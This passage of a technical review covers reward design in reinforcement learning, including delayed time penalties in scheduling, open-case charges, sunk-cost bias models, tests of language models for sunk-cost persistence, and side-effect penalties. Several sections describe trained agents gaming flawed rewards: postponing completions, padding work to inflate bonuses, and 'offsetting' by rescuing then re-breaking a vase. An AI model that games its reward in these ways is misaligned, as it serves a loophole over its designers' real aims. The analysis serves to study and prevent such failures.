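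Pei, Borger and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control*, penalised waiting time on one road network but not on another. On a regular grid of 25 junctions, the penalty for each lane was the queue length plus 0.2 times the cumulative waiting time in seconds, so that no small group of cars would wait indefinitely. A minute of accumulated waiting thus counts for as much as twelve queueing cars. On a model of Monaco's streets, where roads vary in length and capacity, they penalised queue length alone because waiting times there often bring in "excessive reward variance". They also removed waiting time from the controllers' observations in Monaco. This was a practical judgement about noise. They did not train with both rewards on the same network, so it is unclear how much the running total would have hurt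 performance.

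## Time penalties paid only when a job is finished

A designer who wants jobs done quickly can subtract the total time a job took from the reward, but only once the job is finished. For example, the agent receives −40 when it hands over a parcel that took 40 minutes to deliver. Over all deliveries, these penalties add up to the total delivery time, so the reward appears to match the designer's objective. But by the time the agent can hand over the parcel, the 40 minutes have already passed, and the agent is penalised for them only if it completes the handover.

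If a job is ten steps old and needs one more action, finishing it now incurs a penalty of 10, finishing it at the next step incurs 11, and never finishing it incurs none. The penalty is harmless if γ = 1 and the episode can't end until every job is finished, because the agent can't avoid the penalty by leaving a job unfinished, and delay only increases it. Discounting or a fixed episode end can make it harmful.

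With discounting, a job of age $c$ costs $c$ now and $\gamma(c+1)$ one step later, so waiting is cheaper when

$$c>\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

At γ = 0.99 the threshold is 99 steps. Finishing a 200-step-old job incurs a penalty of 200 now, or a discounted penalty of 198.99 one step later, so the agent waits, and the same comparison favours waiting at every later step. For the ten-step-old job, the discounted penalty rises at first and falls below 10 only after about 360 more steps. Over an infinite horizon, the agent still minimises its total discounted penalty by never finishing a job.

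A fixed episode end has a similar effect without any discounting, because jobs still open at the end escape the charge. A bonus for finishing is only a partial cure. With a bonus of 50 per job, finishing stops paying once a job is 50 steps old, much as in the MiniGrid example with the larger deduction. The customers who have waited longest then never get served. (A penalty for quitting, as on the cracked pump, has the opposite effect.)

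### Three published rewards for business processes

Much of the evidence comes from research on business processes, such as handling loan applications. Each application is a *case* that passes through one or more activities. The agent decides which employee does which activity next, or postpones the decision. The usual aim is a short average *cycle time*, the time from a case's arrival to its completion.

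Middelhuis, Bukhsh and colleagues (2025), in *A Rollout-Based Algorithm and Reward Function for Efficient Resource Allocation*, criticise three rewards that earlier researchers had used for this aim. They tested the rewards on six small simulated processes, each with two activities and two employees. A new case arrives every two time units on average, and an episode ends when all 2,500 of its cases are complete.

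The simplest of the three rewards is +1 per completed case. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Resource Allocation in Business Processes* (Żbikowski, Ostapowicz and Gawrysiak, 2021) used it with episodes that stopped after 400 steps. The reward has no time term, so it includes no sunk time. Over 400 steps, the total reward is the number of cases completed, however long each one waited. In the six-process benchmark, every policy that completes all 2,500 cases earns the same undiscounted total of 2,500, so only the discount factor of 0.999 per decision favours speed. Middelhuis and colleagues found that agents trained this way did no better than random assignment.

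A reward of minus the cycle time, given when a job is completed, is the penalty analysed above. Middelhuis and colleagues trace this reward to a 2011 paper by Huang, van der Aalst and colleagues, *Reinforcement learning based resource allocation in business process management*, and warn that an agent can avoid the penalties by postponing completion. They also found that agents trained with this reward did no better than random assignment in their tests.

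The incentive to postpone is weaker in this benchmark than the warning suggests, because an episode can't end with cases still open. At γ = 0.999, a ten-step-old case would have to wait about 6,500 more steps before its discounted penalty fell below 10, but cases arrive for only about 5,000 time units, with roughly one decision per unit. So the best policy under this reward probably does finish cases promptly, and the learner failed to find it. A queue that built up early in training may have trapped the learner, because postponing a case does lower its discounted penalty once the case is more than 999 steps old. The agent also can't see how old the cases are, and the queue lengths it observes are capped at 100.

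### The inverse of the cycle time

The remaining reward, from an earlier paper by the same research group, *Learning policies for resource allocation in business processes* (2023), is 1/(1 + cycle time) for each completed case. It is always positive and is larger for faster completions, so the agent has no reason to avoid completions as such.

The trouble is the shape of the curve. Middelhuis and colleagues compare two pairs of cases. Cycle times of 1 and 10 earn

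$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{11}=\frac{13}{22}\approx 0.59,$$

while cycle times of 5 and 5 earn 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. The pair with the higher reward has the longer average, 5.5 against 5.

Time already spent on a case shrinks the reward for finishing it. Delaying a case by one unit lowers the reward by 1/2 − 1/3 = 0.167 if the case would otherwise finish at age 1, but by only 1/21 − 1/22 = 0.002 if it would otherwise finish at age 20. Both delays add the same amount to the average cycle time, yet the reward makes the newer case 77 times as urgent. This reward makes a case that has fallen behind hardly worth finishing, whereas the traffic penalties on accumulated waiting gave priority to the cars that had waited longest.

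The 2023 paper reports this problem in a process called the N-network. Half the cases need activity I and half need activity J, and only one of the two employees can do I. The agent learned to do J and postpone otherwise, so a long queue built up at I. Adding a penalty of 0.1 for postponing brought the average cycle time to 6.8, still worse than random assignment (6.5) and first-in-first-out (6.0). The evaluation already counted unfinished cases to close a similar loophole, in which a policy that always postponed would have scored a perfect average of zero.

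In the 2025 benchmark, when the inverse reward was used without the penalty for postponing, the N-network's average cycle time was about 2,000 time units, 34,440% above the best possible average of 5.8. The average would be roughly that high if half the cases waited until the others were done.

### Charging for every open case

Middelhuis and colleagues replace all three rewards with a charge at each decision, equal to the number of open cases times the time until the next decision:

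$$r=-|C|\,(t'-t).$$

This adds up to the total cycle time for the same reason that summed queue lengths add up to drivers' lost time. If case $i$ arrives at $a_i$ and finishes at $d_i$, and $N(u)$ cases are open at time $u$, then over an episode that starts empty and stops at time $T$,

$$\int_0^T N(u)\,du=\sum_i\big(\min(d_i,T)-a_i\big).$$

The left side is the sum of the charges, provided the designer starts a new interval whenever a case arrives or leaves. The right side is the total cycle time, with unfinished cases counted up to $T$. For example, suppose one case is open from time 0 to 6 and another from 2 to 5. Their cycle times are 6 and 3, which add up to 9. The charges are 1 × 2, 2 × 3 and 1 × 1, which also add up to 9.

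The agent incurs time penalties while a case is open, so finishing the case adds no penalty for the time already elapsed and prevents further penalties. Keeping the case open therefore incurs a larger penalty than finishing it, at any discount factor.

The repair is an instance of potential-based shaping, although none of the scheduling papers describes it that way. The potential is minus the total age of all open cases. While no case finishes, it falls by the number of open cases times the elapsed time. When a case finishes, it rises by that case's cycle time, which cancels the completion charge. Adding this change in potential to the completion charge gives exactly the open-case charge. At γ = 1, the two rewards therefore have the same best policy if every episode ends with no open cases.

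If cases remain open when an episode ends, the leftover potential penalises the agent for how long they have been open. Grześ's rule would set that potential to zero to preserve the best policy under the original reward. Here the designer should keep it, because the original reward did not penalise the agent for unfinished cases.

### DeepRM and Decima

Computer systems researchers had used penalties of this form for years. In *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) built DeepRM, which decides when to start jobs on a simulated computer cluster. Their main objective was to minimise *slowdown*, a job's time in the system divided by its ideal running time, so a one-minute job delayed by ten minutes has a high slowdown. At each time step, the agent receives a penalty of 1 divided by the ideal running time for each job in the system. With γ =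 1, these penalties sum to the total slowdown. To minimise average completion time instead, the agent receives a penalty of 1 per unfinished job at each step. Episodes run until all jobs finish, so every job is penalised for its full time in the system.

Each agent did best on the objective it was trained for. The agent trained to reduce slowdown averaged a slowdown of 2.81 and a completion time of 17.55 steps. The agent trained to reduce completion time averaged a slowdown of 4.16 and a completion time of 15.08 steps. The best conventional scheduler in the comparison averaged a slowdown of 4.59 and a completion time of 16.25 steps.

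Decima, a scheduler for clusters that run the data-processing system Spark, uses the same penalty, the number of open jobs multiplied by the length of the interval. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2018) describes Decima and justifies the penalty by Little's law, under which the average number of jobs in a system equals the arrival rate times the average time a job spends there. If the arrival rate is steady, keeping fewer jobs open means that jobs finish sooner on average.

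The charge does not remove another weakness in Decima's training. If an episode ends at a predictable time, the agent can learn to put off large jobs until then. A job that needs ten minutes and starts nine minutes before the end will still be unfinished when the episode ends, so starting it does not reduce the charge, while the same nine minutes could clear several short jobs. In a cluster where jobs never stopped arriving, the agent left some large jobs waiting indefinitely. Decima's training therefore ends each episode after a random time drawn from an exponential distribution. This distribution is memoryless, meaning the expected time left is the same however long the episode has run, so there is no final stretch to exploit.

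Ending the episode at random would not fix a penalty charged at completion. If the episode has a probability $p$ of ending at each step, the expected penalty for postponing a job of age $c$ by one step is $(1-p)(c+1)$. This is the discounting formula above with $\gamma = 1 - p$, so the agent again does better to leave old jobs unfinished.

### Separating the reward from the algorithm

Middelhuis and colleagues introduced a learning algorithm along with their reward. From each of 5,000 sampled situations, the algorithm tries every available action, simulating the next 100 decisions 100 times for each. It uses the same random numbers for every action so lucky arrivals don't distort the comparison. A neural network then learns to choose the action with the best average total reward. The processes are small enough to compute the best policy by value iteration, a standard exact method, though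 the researchers had to cap the queue lengths.

A statistical test found no significant difference between the combination and the best policy in any of the six processes. For the earlier method, PPO with the inverse reward, it found none in two of the six. The researchers also trained PPO with the new reward, which helps to separate the effects of the two changes. The table gives the best average cycle time for each process and how far above it each method was.

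| Process | Best cycle time | New algorithm, open-case charge | PPO, inverse reward | PPO, open-case charge | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation | 5.7 | 0.5% | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| High utilisation | 18.0 | 3.8% | 10% | 3,801% | 101% |
| Slow server | 11.7 | 2.6% | 2% | 6,083% | 95% |
| Slow downstream | 10.1 | −0.3% | 0% | 2,422% | 15% |
| N-network | 5.8 | 0.2% | 34,440% | 1% | 12% |
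| Parallel | 9.7 | 1.1% | 15% | 41% | 16% |

With PPO, the open-case charge fixed the problem on the N-network but did worse than the inverse reward on every other process, and catastrophically worse on three of them. So a reward that adds up to exactly the right total was not enough, and much of the six-out-of-six result must be due to the algorithm.

Middelhuis and colleagues offer two reasons for PPO's failures. The first is that every reward is negative, which makes good actions hard to recognise. That seems doubtful as a full explanation, because PPO judges actions relative to a baseline. The second reason is more convincing. Without discounting, the penalty still to come depends on how much of the episode is left, and the agent does not observe the time. The comparison also somewhat favoured the inverse reward, because PPO kept the settings that the 2023 paper had tuned for that reward.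 The discount factor changed along with the reward, from 0.999 to 1.

Nobody seems to have run the new algorithm with the older rewards. It would probably do badly with a charge at completion, because each simulation stops after 100 decisions and an action that delayed a completion past that point would appear to incur no charge. If so, good results require both the open-case charge and a suitable algorithm.

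PPO can learn from this penalty under other conditions, but Lo Bianco, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2025) found it ineffective in *Automated decision-making for dynamic task assignment at scale*. They trained PPO on five simulated processes with parameters taken from event logs, including those of a Dutch lender, a university office and a heavy-machinery producer. The first reward they tried was minus the cycle time, given at completion. They attribute its failure to sparse and delayed feedback, since most assignments earn no reward and the effect of an assignment shows up much later. Their agent could not postpone a decision, so it could not refuse to work, but it could still favour assignments that did not complete a job.

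They then used the open-case charge and proved that it sums to the total cycle time when γ = 1. In week-long simulations, the trained agents beat the strongest simple rule, which gives each activity to the employee who does it fastest, in three of the five processes and tied with it in two. The largest gain was on one of the lender's logs, where the average cycle time fell from 7.0 to 6.3 hours. In four-week simulations, the agent still led on that log, 6.9 hours to 8.6, and tied on the other four. These agents trained on episodes of a fixed length, so they could have learned to defer large jobs as Decima did, but their observations include no clock from which to predict when an episode will end.

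Lo Bianco and colleagues used a different network and different observations from Middelhuis and colleagues, so the contrast between their PPO results has several possible causes. The missing option to postpone is a likely one. An untrained agent that can't postpone keeps its employees busy, so it is less likely to build up a long queue before it learns.

### Early classification of time series

A similar choice about when to charge for delay arises in training a program to monitor a machine. As each reading arrives, the program either waits for more or commits to a verdict, such as "faulty". Waiting improves the verdict but has a cost $C_d(t)$ that grows with time, and a wrong verdict has its own cost. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2025), in *Alert*, trained agents to make this decision and compared two ways of charging for delay. They charged the agent either all of $C_d(t)$ with the verdict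 or the increment $C_d(t)-C_d(t-1)$ at every step. If $C_d(0)=0$, the increments add up to $C_d(t)$, so the totals are equal.

On 30 datasets they found no difference between the two, apart from a possible slight edge for increments at intermediate delay costs. This fits the argument at the start of the section. They set γ = 1 and the agent must give a verdict by a deadline, so it can't avoid the penalty by waiting. The training data also contained the outcome of both waiting and deciding at each of 20 points in every series. The agent therefore didn't have to learn by trial and error that deciding late lowers the reward, which may be why the sparse version did no harm here.

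When Renault and colleagues varied the discount factor, the agent tended to postpone its verdicts, and performance suffered where the penalty for delay was high. Their standard reward penalises delay in increments, so the delay penalty probably isn't the reason. But the agent receives the penalty for a wrong verdict only when it gives the verdict. If the expected penalty is $m$, postponing the verdict by one step reduces the discounted penalty by $(1-\gamma)m$, even if the extra reading is useless.

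Applying the delay penalty at the verdict as well would have strengthened this effect. In the main experiments the penalty grows by about 26% per step, so it is 79 times as large for a verdict at the last of the 20 points as for one at the first. At γ = 0.8, one of the values tested, discounting would leave the last penalty only about 14% larger than the first.

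## Penalties for quitting that grow with past investment

A penalty for quitting may discourage agents from leaving jobs unfinished, but if it grows with the work already done, it can also keep an agent on a job that it should drop, as it did with the robot and the cracked pump. People often act as if they faced such a penalty even when nobody has imposed one. *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who pays $50 for a concert and finds after five minutes that the sound is horrible. Many people would stay, although they would leave if the concert had been free and the $50 is gone whether they stay or leave.

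This is the *sunk cost fallacy*. Researchers who study organisations call it escalation of commitment, and another name is the Concorde fallacy, after the supersonic airliner that its backers kept developing long after it had lost any economic justification. Some psychologists put it down to a rule against waste that people learn as children, others to a wish to justify the original decision. (Past spending can also carry real information, for instance about how long a job will take, which a later section covers.)

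### A gambler who pays to stop

Kleinberg and colleagues model the sunk-cost fallacy with an agent that moves through a series of states towards a goal worth $R$. Each move has a cost, the next state is random, and the agent may stop at any time. A biased agent treats stopping as if it had an extra cost of λ (lambda) times the amount already spent, while reaching the goal adds no such cost. An unbiased agent has λ = 0.

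In their example, a slot machine pays $10 with probability 1/3. As a promotion, the casino charges $3 for the first round and the usual $4 for the second. The first round is worth 10/3 − 3 = 1/3 on average and the second is worth 10/3 − 4 = −2/3, so an unbiased gambler plays once and stops.

Suppose the gambler now has a bias of λ = 1/3. If it is unaware of the bias, it expects to stop after one round, so it plays. If it loses, stopping feels like a loss of 1/3 × 3 = 1, while another round has an expected loss of only 2/3, so it plays again. Its overall expected result is 1/3 − 2/3 × 2/3 = −1/9. A self-aware gambler with the same bias knows it would play again after losing, so it expects to lose 1/9 if it starts. It therefore never plays, and misses the expected gain of 1/3 from playing one round and stopping.

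The unaware agent can do far worse than this. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case that begins with two fair bets. With probability 1/4 the agent loses both, has spent $R$, and can no longer reach any reward. From there, each further step costs λ times everything spent so far. One more step seems no worse than stopping now, because the agent expects to stop without penalty straight afterwards. The construction assumes that the agent continues when indifferent, so it takes the step. This multiplies both its spending and the penalty for stopping by 1 + λ, and the agent faces the same comparison again. With $R$ = 10 and λ = 1/3, ten such steps turn a loss of 10 into a loss of about 178. The expected loss grows exponentially with the number of steps.

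The self-aware agent's shortfall has a firm limit. If $\pi_o$ is the unbiased agent's expected payoff and $\pi_s$ is the self-aware agent's, then

$$\pi_s\ \ge\ \pi_o-\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}R.$$

The proof combines two upper limits on the self-aware agent's shortfall relative to the unbiased agent. The self-aware agent never starts on a plan with a negative expected payoff, so its shortfall is at most $\pi_o$. It may carry on where the unbiased agent would stop, but after spending $K$ it does so only if the expected further loss is at most λ$K$. Let $L$ be the unbiased agent's average spending on attempts that it abandons, counting successful attempts as zero. The shortfall is then at most λ$L$. Since $\pi_o$ is what remains of the prize after all spending, $\pi_o+L$ cannot exceed $R$, so the shortfall is at most λ$(R-\pi_o)$. The smaller of the two limits is largest when they are equal,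 so the shortfall is at most λ$R$/(1 + λ). For λ = 1/3 this is a quarter of the prize.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a tighter limit of about $0.37\lambda R$ for projects in which each stage either succeeds or leads to another stage. They also show that computing the self-aware agent's best plan can be extremely hard, because its choice in each state depends on how much it spent to get there.

### A seller with twelve days

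*Sequential Selling with Sunk Cost Bias* (Kawase and Nakayoshi, 2026) applies the same bias to someone selling an item such as a used car. One offer arrives each day, and keeping the car for another day costs $c$. On the last day, $T$, the seller must accept that day's offer. By day $t$ the seller has spent $c(t-1)$ on parking and upkeep, and a biased seller values a sale that day at $\lambda c(t-1)$ less than the price. Every seller eventually sells, so this penalty applies to every exit, whereas the gambler's applied only to giving up.

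The worked example has 12 days, a daily cost of 1, λ = 1, and offers spread uniformly between 0 and 8. An unbiased seller can work backwards from the last day. The offer on day 12 will average 4 and waiting for it costs 1, so on day 11 the seller should accept any offer of at least 3. Earlier in the sale, the seller has more chances of a good offer, so the threshold is higher and settles at about 4.

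Kawase and Nakayoshi describe three biased sellers, who all feel the same penalty on a sale today but make different assumptions about the penalty on a later sale. These are the lowest offers they accept and their expected profits, not counting the imaginary penalty:

| Seller | Penalty expected on a later sale | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 6 | Day 11 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | none | 4.00 | 6.00 | 8.98 | 13.00 | 3.120 |
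| Naive | the same as today's | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.98 | 3.00 | 5.000 |
| Sophisticated | what it will be by then | 2.34 | 2.34 | 2.34 | 2.00 | 4.757 |

The optimistic seller raises its threshold by about 1 a day to make up for what it has spent. From day 6 the threshold is above 8, and no offer is that high. The seller has about a one in five chance of reaching that point without selling. If it does, it pays for storage until day 12 and then sells for an average of 4, after spending 11.

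The naive seller behaves exactly like an unbiased one. It applies the same penalty to selling today and to selling later, so the penalty cancels, as the past term $f(h_t)$ did in the proof about the pump.

For the sophisticated seller, each day of waiting costs 1 in upkeep and adds 1 to the penalty. Kawase and Nakayoshi prove that this seller acts exactly like an unbiased seller whose daily cost is (1 + λ)$c$, which is 2 here. It waits 0.4 days on average and gets 5.17, while an unbiased seller with a daily cost of 1 waits one day and gets 6.

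The two papers use "naive" and "sophisticated" differently. Kleinberg and colleagues' naive gambler feels a penalty for stopping now but expects none later. It corresponds to Kawase and Nakayoshi's optimistic seller, which does worst, and not to their naive seller, which makes no mistakes. The sophisticated gambler foresees its own behaviour but judges a plan by the real money it will win or lose, whereas the sophisticated seller counts future penalties as losses.

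Other patterns of offers can produce a larger shortfall than this example. Kawase and Nakayoshi calculate that the largest possible shortfall is λ$c(T-1)(T-2)/2$ for the optimistic seller and λ$c(T-1)$ for the sophisticated one, or 55 and 11 with the numbers above. A higher holding cost can help an optimistic seller. With no deadline and a holding cost of 1 a day, the seller has about a 20% chance of never selling and paying that cost for ever. At 4 a day, it accepts the first offer, which averages 4.

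### What a trained agent would do

Neither paper is about reward functions, so applying the models to trained agents is an inference. The main difference is that the gambler's and the seller's penalties are purely psychological, while a learner receives the penalties in its reward and learns to expect them. A far-sighted learner therefore resembles the sophisticated seller.

Suppose a designer who wants an agent to persist deducts λ times the cost so far whenever the agent leaves a job, whether it has finished or given up. A total cost of $C$ then lowers the episode's return by (1 + λ)$C$. At γ = 1, the learner behaves as if every step cost 1 + λ times as much, and the amount already spent does not affect its decisions. For the original pump, which takes two hours to repair on average, repairing until it works now earns 6 − 2(1 + λ), while scrapping it on arrival earns 1. If λ is above 1.5,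 the robot scraps every pump on arrival, including those worth 4 to an unpenalised robot.

A penalty on giving up alone, as in the gambler's case, is more complicated. Consider an agent that has spent $K$ and is thinking of making one more attempt, at cost $c$ with success probability $p$, before it quits. If the attempt fails, the penalty grows by λ$c$. If it succeeds, the agent escapes a penalty of λ$K$. Compared with having no penalty at all, the case for the extra attempt changes by

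$$\lambda\big[pK-(1-p)c\big].$$

At the slot machine after one loss, this is 1/3 × (1 − 8/3) = −5/9, so the penalty makes a far-sighted learner less willing to play the second round. The learner also won't play the first round. Playing once and then quitting has an expected return of 1/3 − 2/3 × 1 = −1/3, and playing on is even worse if the penalty also applies after a second loss. If the penalty doesn't apply then, playing both rounds has an expected return of −1/9, which is still worse than not playing.

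With a large $K$ and a real chance of success, the expression turns positive. This is a weaker form of what happened on the cracked pump, where the robot could keep trying until it succeeded and so was certain to escape the penalty. A far-sighted learner can therefore persist too long if it gets bad news after investing. But when $p$ = 0 the expression is −λ$c$, so every further step leaves the learner worse off and it quits at once. The runaway losses in Kleinberg and colleagues' construction require a planner that ignores its own future penalties.

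Discounting can produce such a planner. A learner with γ = 0 compares a penalty of 1 for leaving the slot machine with an expected loss of 2/3 for staying, and plays on exactly as the unaware gambler does. (With the pump's hourly charge, the short-sighted robot was the one that behaved well.) Intermediate values of γ delay the problem. If success is impossible and each step costs $c$, paying for ever has a discounted cost of $c/(1-\gamma)$, so never quitting is better than quitting now once

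$$\lambda K>\frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

With λ = $c$ = 1, this happens after the agent has spent 100 at γ = 0.99, but after only 5 at γ = 0.8. A learner early in training may make the same mistake at any γ, because its value estimates don't yet include the later penalties.

*The Courage to Stop*, from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), has a closely related title but is about wasteful data collection. Agents that run unpromising episodes to the end fill their training data with uninformative experience, and the paper proposes cutting such episodes short. No term in the reward depends on what the agent has already spent.

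### Bonuses that refund the cost

The mirror image of a quitting penalty is a completion bonus that grows with the effort made. A designer might add one so that agents don't avoid hard jobs. Suppose finishing pays $R$ plus α (alpha) times the cost so far. At γ = 1, a job that the agent finishes after spending $C$ returns

$$R+\alpha C-C=R-(1-\alpha)C,$$

so the effective cost falls to 1 − α of the real one. The derivation mirrors the seller's result, and neither paper on the fallacy includes it.

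The bonus makes bad jobs look good well before α reaches 1. Repairing a cracked pump earns 6 but takes ten hours on average, for a net reward of 6 − 10 = −4, so scrapping it for 1 is better. With the bonus, the net reward for repairing it becomes 6 − 10(1 − α), which exceeds the scrap value whenever α is above 0.5.

The bonus for finishing also implicitly penalises quitting, because an agent that gives up forfeits the bonus its past work has built up. With α = 0.4, a robot that finds the pump already cracked on arrival would earn 6 − 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 0 for repairing it and 1 for scrapping it, so it scraps the pump. If the crack appears after six hours of work, carrying on earns 6 − 10 + 0.4 × 16 = 2.4 and scrapping still earns 1, so the robot carries on. The pump and the work ahead are the same in both cases, so the different decision is due only to the six hours already worked.

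Above α = 1 the agent makes a profit on wasted effort. Suppose the robot has fixed the pump but can go on tinkering before it reports the job as done. At α = 1.5, every idle hour costs 1 and adds 1.5 to the bonus, and without discounting the robot tinkers until the deadline. Discounting sets a limit, because delay also shrinks the payment already earned. After $K$ hours of work at a cost of 1 each, another hour of padding pays only while

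$$\gamma\alpha-1>(1-\gamma)(R+\alpha K).$$

With γ = 0.99 and a prize of 6, the robot reports the job after 29 hours. A designer who wants to give larger bonuses for harder jobs can avoid this problem by setting the bonus beforehand, using an estimate of the job's difficulty that doesn't depend on how much the agent invests.

### Do language models honour sunk costs?

Language models train on text by people who commit the sunk-cost fallacy and on textbooks that warn against it, so they could learn either to commit it or to avoid it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, scored 20 models for 30 biases on a scale from −1 to 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.12 for escalation of commitment, compared with 0.60 for anchoring, the tendency to be influenced by a number mentioned beforehand.

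*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) reports four studies of OpenAI's o4-mini, with very different results. The first adapts a classic experiment on people. The model plays a finance executive who gives $10 million to one of two company divisions, learns how that division did over the next five years, and then divides another $20 million between the two. People tend to give a failing division more if they made the first choice themselves, but the model gave it less. After bad results, the division received $4.65 million on average if the model had made the first choice and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. After good results, it received more than $14 million on average in both cases.

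In the second study, the model advised a vice-president and never endorsed a plan to reinvest in a failing division. But it endorsed only 5.6% of plans to reinvest in a successful division, while endorsing 85.8% of plans to move money away from it, which is hard to reconcile with any sensible investment rule. The answers may have depended more on the wording of each plan than on past spending.

Escalation appeared in the other two studies. Barkett and colleagues counted escalation in 99.2% of cases when two copies of the model discussed the second investment as equals, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other advised. The effect may be real, but the reported figures are inconsistent. The average share going to the consumer division is 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, the same numbers as the escalation rates. The groups are almost equal in size, so the average over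 both should be about 0.73, but the reported average is 0.487.

In the last study, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for two decades. On average, it gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues compared this with an even split rather than with the model's allocation under a prompt without the history. The character also held stock options tied to the division, feared for his job, and had a divorce and a child's college fees to pay for. The options gave him a forward-looking reason to prop up the division, whatever he had spent on it before. The prompt also asked the model to decide as a leader confronting sunk costs, which comes close to telling it what behaviour to act out.

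Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, isolated the effect of past investment much more cleanly. He gave gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, decisions about whether to continue a project, with and without a sentence about money already invested. He varied whether the prompt named the experiment, whether the scenario came from a textbook or was newly invented, and what personality the model was asked to adopt. The sentence made no difference in nine of the twelve combinations, and in the other three it shifted the rate of continuing by less than two percentage points, compared with about 35 points for people.

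The same model went along with a group's obviously wrong answer in 83% of trials when the prompt named the famous conformity experiment, and in none when it didn't. Because naming an experiment can change the model's behaviour this much, the absence of a sunk-cost effect even in the named version is informative. However, the sunk-cost prompts stated outright that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning was more cost-effective, which might have hidden a moderate bias.

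Bose and Barkett et al. disagree less than their headline numbers suggest. In the investment study that varied responsibility for the first choice and little else, o4-mini showed no escalation either. It did escalate when the prompt added a second agent or a character with a lot to lose.

Both groups asked for decisions about a described situation. Two other studies gave models tasks in which they had to act, and found more persistence. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had models answer questions by searching small collections of invented documents. Before a model began, they added ten searches along a dead-end route to its record. For comparison, they used ten searches of the same form and length on irrelevant documents. The earlier searches didn't count against the budget of 12 tool calls, so they were a sunk cost.

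Eight of the nine models were less likely to switch to the productive route after the dead end. For seven of them, the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points, including 15 points for Claude Opus 5 and 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, had its switching rate fall from 87% to 23.5%. The ninth, MiniMax M2.5, always switched.

This is good evidence that a record of failed work can keep a model on the wrong path, but respect for past effort may not be the cause. The dead-end searches were on topic, so they could reasonably serve as a hint about where to look, and the prompt included an instruction to continue from where the model had left off. Xiao and Yu detected no difference in switching whether they described the same work as the model's own or as a previous assistant's, which counts against self-justification as the explanation, at least for these models.

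*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) adapts a game that psychologists had built to study the sunk-cost fallacy. The player fills fishing nets, each with a single kind of animal, and loses the contents of a half-full net by switching to another kind. The offers change over time, so switching is often the better choice. The score measures how much better the alternative had to be before a player abandoned a net, after allowing for the half-full net's future value. A perfect player scores 0, and people averaged 3.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.5, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, instead gave up too early.

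The persistence hurt GPT-5's score. It filled 36.7 nets on average, compared with 38.6 for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro filled 39.0, because it nearly always chose the best alternative when it did switch. But a player may stick to one animal out of habit or poor planning, and we can't distinguish these from a reluctance to waste the catch by looking at the score.

None of these experiments shows whether a term in the reward function caused the behaviour. The researchers tested finished models and changed only the prompts, so the persistence could come from human text, the instructions or some part of training. To test the cause directly, researchers could train copies of one model on the same long tasks, some with a flat penalty for giving up and others with one that grows with the steps taken, and then give every copy Xiao and Yu's matched histories. They should also record how often each copy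 attempts a task at all, since a far-sighted learner may respond to the growing penalty by not starting.

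## Rewards measured against a past baseline

Many rewards compare the present with something the agent can no longer change, such as the state of the world when it started, its last score, or what would have happened without it. Today's result may become tomorrow's baseline, as with the robot rewarded for repairing more pumps than the day before. The agent may also move the world away from the baseline and then be penalised for the difference at every later step.

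### Penalties for side effects

An agent whose task is to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way if nothing in its reward mentions vases. Designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone, so some add a penalty for changing the world at all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the whole reward as

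$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β (beta) sets the weight of the penalty. They compare three baselines. The *starting-state baseline* is the state in which the agent began. The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action only.

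The starting-state baseline makes the agent responsible for everything that happens. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a belt carries a dish towards a customer, who eats it. The meal counts as damage because nobody can restore an eaten dish. The agent can prevent this by taking the dish off the belt, and it did so when this baseline was combined with either of two measures that grade the size of a change, although removing the dish didn't help it reach its goal. The inaction baseline solves the problem because the customer would also have eaten the dish if the agent had done nothing.

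### The vase on the conveyor belt

The inaction baseline also has a problem. In another test, a belt carries a vase towards the end, where it will fall off and break. If the agent lifts the vase off in time, it earns 50. Moving around costs it nothing, and each episode runs for 20 steps.

Suppose the agent incurs a penalty of 1 at every step on which the vase's state differs from the baseline. It takes the vase off the belt at the first step and earns 50. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. If the agent leaves the vase in safety, it incurs 20 penalties and ends with 30. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks, the penalties stop after four steps and the agent ends with 46. The best policy is therefore to save the vase, collect the reward and then destroy it. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

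Changing β doesn't help in this example. Any positive penalty gives the agent a reason to put the vase back, and with β above 12.5 even the four penalties exceed the prize, so the agent never touches the vase. As with the pump robot's hourly charge, the agent incurs a new penalty at every step for something it has already done. The robot could stop the charges only by ending the job, whereas this agent can stop its penalties by undoing its work.

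One of the measures, *relative reachability*, counts saving a vase as damage. It is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states, compared with the baseline, and a state counts as less reachable the longer it takes to reach. After the rescue, every state with a broken vase is several steps further away than in the baseline, so the measure registers a loss. The penalty disappears if the measure ignores distance and counts only losses, because the agent could still break the vase.

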